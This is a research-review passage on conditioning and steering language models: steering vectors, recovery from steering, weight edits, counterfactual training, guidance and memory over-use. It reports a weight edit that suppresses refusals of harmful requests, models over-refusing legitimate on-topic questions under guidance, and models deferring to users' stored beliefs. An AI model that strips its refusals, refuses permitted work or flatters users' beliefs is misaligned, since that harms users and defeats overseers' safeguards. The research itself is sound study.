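The shares vary widely between the three groups of tasks Billa analysed. The first diagnosis is also open to question, because an activation could point away from the vector if the vector represents the concept badly. Every answer was a single token, so these tests could not detect a model that recovers later in its reply.

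A steering vector's strength matters as much as its layer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built vectors for two tasks by a related method. They compared each vector's length with the size of the change in the model's activations when the examples in its prompt had correct answers instead of shuffled ones. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors the same size as that change did very little, so a weak effect at a modest strength doesn't necessarily mean that the model is resisting.

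A strong effect doesn't prove that the vector represents the intended behaviour. The Llama model responded selectively to the vector for its task, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured directions of the same length. Testers therefore need to compare the steering vector with control vectors of equal length. Shih and colleagues chose both settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

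### Recovery while steering continues

Sometimes a steering vector works at first, but the model then returns to its task. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous steering resistance. The researchers asked five models to explain everyday tasks, such as organising a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated subject. They took the vectors from sparse autoencoder features and set each one's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored the attempts before and after them.

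In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, with an odd reference to optics. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in under 1%, but size may not be the reason, because they were also trained differently and three of them are Gemma models with a different architecture. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they would miss a model that drifted back without saying so.

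Several controls narrow the explanation:

- Without steering, none of 7,892 replies contained a restart.
- Vectors made from Wikipedia articles, without a sparse autoencoder, gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.
- Recovery peaked at moderate strengths. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering produced repetitive text.
- When the researchers gave the unsteered model the opening of an off-topic reply, it restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison with steering on, the model restarted 2% to 3% of the time and about half of the restarts helped.

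The last control shows that a model can restart just from reading its own off-topic text, without detecting the vector. But it is harder to explain how the model then stays on topic while the vector is still steering it away. McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text on a 100-point scale. Text with no helpful opening scored 8.7, a continuation of a relevant opening scored 30.4, and text after a natural restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent relevant text explains only about half of the improvement. The comparison may overstate the other half, because the restarts came only from replies that had recovered, while the other continuations were not selected for recovery.

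Researchers also looked for features involved in recovery and identified 26 candidates. Switching these off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, but that is only about three replies in 240.

Prompting had a much larger effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts helped with or without the instruction, so the instruction made the model try more often but didn't make each attempt more likely to succeed.

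Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic replies that went off topic and then corrected themselves, computing the loss only on the corrections. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the model restarted, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. They did not steer the model during training, though doing so might have taught it to recover more effectively.

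Even Llama-3.3-70B recovered explicitly in fewer than one in 25 replies, so this kind of recovery can't explain most weak steering effects. All the vectors pushed models towards irrelevant subjects, so a vector that keeps the model on the subject, such as one that makes a tutor give hints, may not trigger a restart.

### Steering built into the weights

An operator can also build steering into a model permanently. Instead of adding a fixed vector, this method shrinks or enlarges the part of the activations that already lies along a direction d of length 1. To shrink it, the operator changes each weight matrix W that writes to the activations passed between layers:

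W′ = W − a(ddᵀW)

When a is 1, the matrix no longer writes anything along d. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the behaviour instead.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five models (3 to 14 billion parameters) in two ways, to suppress refusals and to shorten answers. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each edited model, either on example answers or with a reward model. The table gives averages over the five models.

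| Behaviour | Original | Edited | After training on examples | After training on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Refusals largely returned after fine-tuning, although only about 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. Yet in all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the weight edit that had suppressed them. It changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but mostly without restoring the original pattern. The refusals apparently came from another mechanism, which the researchers did not trace. Finding the edit still in the weights therefore does not prove that it still works.

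Glass and colleagues conclude that the behaviour reverts more when training opposes it more strongly. The refusal results fit this, since the examples showed refusals directly while the reward model only gave harmful answers low scores. But SOLAR-10.7B also lost all of its brevity after training on examples, even though the examples contained little that explicitly encouraged long answers. The two kinds of training also used different datasets, and the researchers did not vary the amount of opposing data.

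The experiments did not cover larger models, fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights, or quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. They also did not include reapplying the steering after fine-tuning to see whether the refusals that returned still depended on the same direction. The results don't directly cover vectors added at run time, which an operator can recompute after fine-tuning.

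### Finding out why a vector has little effect

Suppose a steering vector meant to make the tutor give hints barely changes its replies. The vector may be bad, it may be applied at the wrong layer or strength, or the model may be actively recovering from the steering. The following checks help tell these causes apart.

1. Make separate vectors from two halves of the training pairs. If they point in different directions, collect more pairs. If they agree but the individual differences still scatter widely, more pairs are unlikely to help, and there may be no single direction for hints.
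2. Try the vector on new questions in several layers and at several strengths, recording the effect on each question. At each setting, also try random vectors and vectors for other behaviours, all of the same length. If some setting clearly beats these controls, the original layer or strength was wrong. If none does, but the tutor gives hints when asked in writing, suspect the vector.
3. Using a setting that affects the start of replies, generate long replies and score them section by section. Recovery would appear as a reply that begins with hints and then turns into a full solution. Check the program's log to make sure that it was still adding the vector at that point.
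4. Write the opening of a full solution, about as long as the hints in those replies, and let the tutor continue it with steering on. If the continuation moves towards hints, the vector still has force that far into a reply, which makes recovery the likelier explanation for step 3. If it doesn't, the vector may only influence how replies begin.

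## How to repair a model that ignores its condition and check the result

A repair has to match the cause. For example, better training questions won't help a tutor whose reward depends only on the correct final answer. The table lists a repair to try first for each cause, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Cause | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The model registers the condition, but its default wins | Restate the condition just before the question, or use guidance at run time |
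| The loss charges for using the condition | Weaken the penalty, then try a method such as swap-guided learning |
| Training outputs disobey their conditions | Correct or delete those outputs |
| The reward ignores the condition | Score each reply against its own condition |
| The condition never varies | Reword it, and add conditions that call for different outputs |
| The main input reveals the condition, or the weights already hold the answer | Add examples in which the same main input needs a different answer |

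A developer who can't add such examples can use the indicator token to mark existing ones that depend on their context. Changing the training objective, as LangForce does for robots, usually takes more work and tuning.

### Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example repeats a main input with a different condition and the answer that condition requires. For the tutor, the same algebra question would appear once with the hint instruction and a hint, and once with the full-answer instruction and a solution. The question no longer predicts the type of reply, so ignoring the instruction adds a full bit of loss per example. Mutually exclusive tasks apply the same idea to whole tasks.

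When the condition is a supplied document, *COFFEQA* (2026) has a language model rewrite a passage so that it supports a different answer. The rewrite changes only the old answer and any words that depend on it grammatically. Keeping the edits small matters because a model could otherwise use another difference between the two versions, such as their style, to choose its answer.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* trained models to answer if a passage contained the evidence and to decline if it didn't. When the two kinds of example came from mismatched sources, models could learn to recognise the source instead of checking the evidence. A higher proportion of examples with answers made models answer without evidence more often, and a higher proportion of examples of declining made them decline more often even when the evidence was there.

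*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compares methods trained on ConFiQA, a set of questions about passages with altered facts. The correct answer to each question is the one in the passage. The paper's own method, ProbeRAG, has three parts.

1. GPT-4o splits the passage into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question.
2. A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and marks the ones that contradict the model's parametric knowledge.
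3. Fine-tuning on ConFiQA includes an extra loss that rewards attention to the marked statements.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's answers exactly matched the correct ones. Context-DPO is an older method that trains a model to prefer answers that follow the passage. FaithEval and this version of SQuAD also contain conflicts, but none of the methods used them for training.

| Method | ConFiQA, one-step questions | FaithEval | SQuAD |
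|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.0% | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| Context-DPO | 76.7% | 53.7% | 45.8% |
| ProbeRAG without the attention loss | 86.4% | 50.9% | 40.2% |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7% | 64.4% | 53.3% |

All three trained versions improved greatly on new questions from ConFiQA, but only the full method clearly improved on the other tests. Training on counterfactual passages seems to have taught the model more about handling ConFiQA's conflicts than about using passages in general. Context-DPO didn't help Qwen3-8B even on ConFiQA (64.2% before, 63.9% after). Counterfactual training can also lower accuracy on ordinary passages, as Goyal and colleagues found with SQuAD.

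Forcing more attention onto the conflicting statements didn't solve this. ProbeRAG worked best when the attention loss made up 10% to 30% of the total loss. Above that, attention to the statements kept rising but performance fell.

### Covering the range of preferences

When the condition is a set of numerical weights, such as 70% speed and 30% energy saving for a walking robot, the developer has to decide which weights to use in training.

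Relabelling is a way to get more out of the stored episodes that reinforcement learning often reuses. If a robot was meant to reach a door but reached a window, the program stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach the window. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested relabelling on preferences by replacing the preference weights the robot had received with the trade-off it achieved. Across 36 combinations of algorithm and simulated task, relabelling did harm in 19, helped in one and made no clear difference in 16.

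Reaching the window shows how to reach it, but a robot that falls over after a few steps hasn't shown the best way to achieve whatever mix of speed and energy use it happened to have. With repeated relabelling, the model trains on a narrow cluster of preferences and gets worse at the rest. Bonin and colleagues call this preference coverage collapse.

Abandoned preference mass measures the harm from relabelling as the share of preferences for which the model achieves less than 90% of the value achieved by a model trained without relabelling. It averaged 69% in the harmed settings. The training error did not reveal this harm, since it was smaller for relabelled preferences than for the original ones in 34 of the 36 settings.

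Their repair blends the two sets of weights:

weights used = 0.75 × weights requested + 0.25 × weights achieved

If the request was (0.5, 0.5) and the robot achieved (0.9, 0.1), the model trains on a blend of the two, (0.6, 0.4). Blending cut the abandoned mass to 6% and restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed settings. In one of those settings, Bonin and colleagues also tried relabelling part of the data. Relabelling half of it did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some harm, and relabelling all of it caused a collapse, so a minority of genuine requests may be enough to preserve coverage.

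Even genuine requests can cover the range of possible requests poorly. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained Llama 2 7B with prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and weighted the rewards to match. They first tried drawing the weights from three fixed distributions. The distribution that favoured balanced weights worked best when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

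Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. It treats the choice of weights as an adversary that looks for the model's weak points:

max over the model, min over α, of E[w · r], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here w is the set of weights, r the rewards for each objective, and α the settings that determine which weights are common. Each round of training has three steps.

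1. Draw weights from the current distribution, generate a small batch of replies and score them.
2. Shift the distribution towards weights that produced low scores.
3. Draw new weights from it and train the model on its replies to them.

MAESTRO matched or beat the fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives, with a larger advantage on humour and helpfulness. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for eleven separate models, one for each set of weights. After training on one pair of objectives, the model also responded to weights for the other pair, over a range four to five times as wide as the base model's. This suggests that it had learned to use the weights, not just to associate particular prompts with particular styles. One weakness is that a low score may mean that no reply could do well under those weights, in which case the extra training is wasted.

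### Dropout of the main input

A developer can also make the condition more useful by hiding part of the main input during training. Fernandes and colleagues trained translation models with context-aware word dropout, which replaces random words in the source sentence with a placeholder but leaves the context intact. This encourages the model to use the context to fill in what is missing, and at test time it receives the full sentence.

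The table gives results for English-to-German systems trained from scratch, both without dropout and with each word hidden 20% of the time. Pronoun accuracy comes from ContraPro, a test set where the right pronoun depends on earlier text.

| Context the system receives | BLEU | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 → 27.0 | 43.0% without dropout |
| Previous translated sentence | 26.6 → 27.3 | 57.4% → 60.7% |
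| Previous sentence in both languages | 26.9 → 27.2 | 61.1% → 65.5% |
| Previous translated sentence, through a separate encoder | 26.6 → 27.3 | 42.9% → 47.6% |

Dropout raised BLEU about as much for the system with no context as for the systems with context, so most of that gain came from dropout's general benefits. The pronoun scores are better evidence that dropout increased the use of context. Without dropout, the system with a separate encoder did no better than one with no context, and adding dropout made it use the context a little. CXMI also rose with the dropout rate.

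The method did much less for systems with extensive pretraining. Their pronoun accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.5% with the previous translated sentence, and fell from 80.3% to 80.0% with both languages. Hiding too many words also forces the model to guess, because the context often can't supply what is missing.

### Dropout of the condition

Randomly dropping the condition during training teaches a model to work both with and without it. With a set probability, the training program replaces the condition with a marker that means "no condition", as *Pronunciation Editing for Finnish Speech using Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (2025) describes for a speech model. Dropping the condition doesn't make the model rely on it more, and a high dropout rate mainly gives the model practice in working without it.

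Condition dropout is useful when some users will have no profile or some questions will come with no document. It also makes the removal test fairer because the model, unlike Romanova and colleagues' news classifier, has been trained on examples without the condition.

### Guidance at run time

Once a model can work both ways, an operator can amplify the difference that the condition makes. *Generative Models* (2026) traces this technique, classifier-free guidance, to a 2022 paper by Ho and Salimans on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. For a choice between two outputs, guidance multiplies the odds without the condition by the odds ratio the condition produces, raised to a power w:

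guided odds = odds without × (odds with / odds without)^w

Suppose the tutor gives a hint with probability 0.2 without the instruction and 0.3 with it. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43, so the instruction multiplies the odds by about 1.71. With w = 2, the guided odds are 0.25 × 1.71² ≈ 0.73, which is a probability of 0.42. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary 0.3, and setting it to 0 gives 0.2.

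For a language model, the same calculation applies to the score of every possible next token, before the model converts scores into probabilities:

guided score = score without + w × (score with − score without)

Guidance raises the odds ratio to a power, so it changes nothing when a model ignores its condition completely, because the ratio is then 1. Guidance can help tutor B, whose instruction makes a hint slightly more likely, but not tutor A, whose instruction has no effect.

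In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied guidance to system prompts in five models. They compared the prompt with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", rather than with no prompt. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | w = 1 (no guidance) | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions followed | 71.8% | 80.3% | 76.7% |
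| Off-topic questions refused, as instructed | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| On-topic questions accepted | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |
| Maths accuracy when playing a weak student | 43.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Maths accuracy when playing a strong student | 83.5% | 75.5% | 65.5% |

Guidance made the model better at refusing off-topic questions and at playing a weak student, both of which go against its training to be helpful. But the model also refused many questions it should have answered. Acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models in Dong and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as stable. At w = 3, four of the five models followed checkable instructions less often than with no guidance.

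When the condition is a supplied document, the result depends on which second prompt the original is compared with. *Accept or Repair* (2026) describes methods that use a second prompt with no passage, another example's passage, or the opposite instruction. Comparing against another example's passage should cancel out effects that any passage would have.

Context-aware decoding, the version of guidance that compares predictions with and without the passage, has done poorly in recent tests. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, it lowered the exact-match rate in 14 of 15 combinations of model and test, possibly because a passage makes many tokens besides the right answer more likely, and guidance amplifies them all. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) found that the method did 13.6% worse than ordinary decoding on average when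 the passage agreed with the model's memory. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) also criticizes the method for assuming that the passage is reliable, when the model's memory is sometimes the better source.

Guidance takes two predictions for every step of output, and strong guidance makes outputs less varied, as *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes. These drawbacks may help explain why, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), few operators of large language models use it. But guidance may not be needed throughout a reply. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) studied language models that start with all tokens hidden and fill them in gradually. The researchers could switch guidance off partway through, at a point chosen for each prompt, without a meaningful loss on any of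 13 tasks.

### The cost of over-conditioning

A repair that makes a model use its condition more may also make the model use it where it shouldn't. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored memories about users in their system prompts. The median failure rate was 53% on 200 cases where a memory from one part of life should stay out of a reply about another, 97.8% on 200 cases where the model should not defer to the user's stored beliefs, and 16.5% on 100 cases where the model needed a memory to answer well.

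| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Deferred to stored beliefs | Failed to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |

The first two columns overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers searched for cases that would make models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three replies went wrong. When they gave the models randomly chosen memories instead, the use of irrelevant memories fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so most of that use was due to the content of the original memories.

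How well models used helpful memories was only weakly related to how well they left out irrelevant ones, so a single score for memory use would hide a weakness in either one. Simple filters reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, average failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful ones rose from 20% to 97%. When a language model chose the memories, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31% and failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%, but the models still deferred to stored beliefs about as often.

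*OP-Bench* (2026) also tests for over-conditioning on memories. According to *PersonaMem-v3*, OP-Bench covers irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Automatic evaluators may miss such faults. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own questions, and some of the answers drew on their stored memories. They didn't consistently prefer these answers, and they liked heavy personalisation less. Automatic evaluators favoured the answers that used memories more often than the users did, so optimising against such an evaluator could make over-conditioning worse.

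### What the model may lose elsewhere

Training a model to use one kind of condition can weaken its response to another. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions, on tasks that required it to rely on supplied text. Its score for following open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%. Part of the drop came from shorter replies, but the score still fell by 22.0% among replies similar in length to the original ones. Conversely, when they instruction-tuned a model trained to rely on supplied text, its faithfulness score on summaries and free-form answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

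Training on a mix of instruction-following and faithfulness data reduced the conflict between the two goals. Wu and colleagues got better results by sampling several replies from the resulting model, scoring them for both qualities and training it further on the best. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

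Later work suggests that the conflict depends on the model and the training data. Qwen3-8B, the exception in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, agreed with contradictory text 18.1% more after instruction tuning. Peng and colleagues' training on constraints mostly left general abilities intact. But models that learn to depend on supplied text still tend to do worse without it. *Search From the Start* (2026) found this even in a model that learned to search for documents starting in pretraining. The model followed supplied evidence more closely than the baseline models but did worse when it had to answer from memory.

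### An acceptance check

Before repairing the model, the developer should set aside test cases, decide what scores would be acceptable, and run the tests on the unrepaired model. The repaired model must use new conditions correctly, ignore irrelevant ones, and still work when no condition is given.

**Unseen conditions** include new wordings and demands for an instruction, and new users for a profile. For documents, *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage, each with a different invented name, number or date in the same place, and asks the same question about both. The model can't know either answer from training, so it has to get both from the text.

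*One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks a model conditioned on numerical weights by raising one weight in steps and measuring how much the matching behaviour and the other behaviours change. Selectivity is the average change in the matching behaviour divided by the average change in the others. The paper also counts how often a higher weight produces more of the matching behaviour than a lower one, which would reveal a model whose behaviour changes in the wrong direction.

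In one set of tests with a simulated humanoid robot, combining the objectives early in training gave an intended change of 0.454, an unintended change of 0.285 and a selectivity of 1.61. Combining them later reduced the intended change to 0.232 and the unintended change to 0.108, but raised selectivity to 2.16. The developer therefore has to decide whether a wide range or precise control matters more.

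The tester should pair ordinary questions with irrelevant conditions and check that the answers stay as good as before. *Encode Once, Answer Many* does this by asking general-knowledge questions after the model has absorbed a random passage. For user preferences, the tester can label the correct behaviour in advance using Feng and colleagues' three categories (ignore, support or dominate). The test set needs cases from all three, because a model that ignores every preference would pass a test made only of irrelevant ones.

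**Testing without the condition.** If the model should still answer without its condition, you can compare its score with that of the unrepaired model and, if possible, a no-condition comparator. If it should answer only from a supplied document, you can remove the key fact and check that it declines. Many current models fail this test. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0% of questions when the key information was missing and declined to answer 7.5% when it was present. Qwen3.6-27B answered without the information 27.9% of the time, and 56.6% when it reasoned first.

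A repair may not survive the next round of fine-tuning, even if the new data seem unrelated. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under 15 different contexts, such as fixed system prompts and personas. What a model learned in one context sometimes stayed there and sometimes spread to others. Earlier training under the default context could also make later learning spread more widely. So a tutor that learns to give full solutions under one company's prompt may start giving them under another company's prompt that asks for hints only. The developer should rerun all the tests after each round of training, using cases kept out of the training data.
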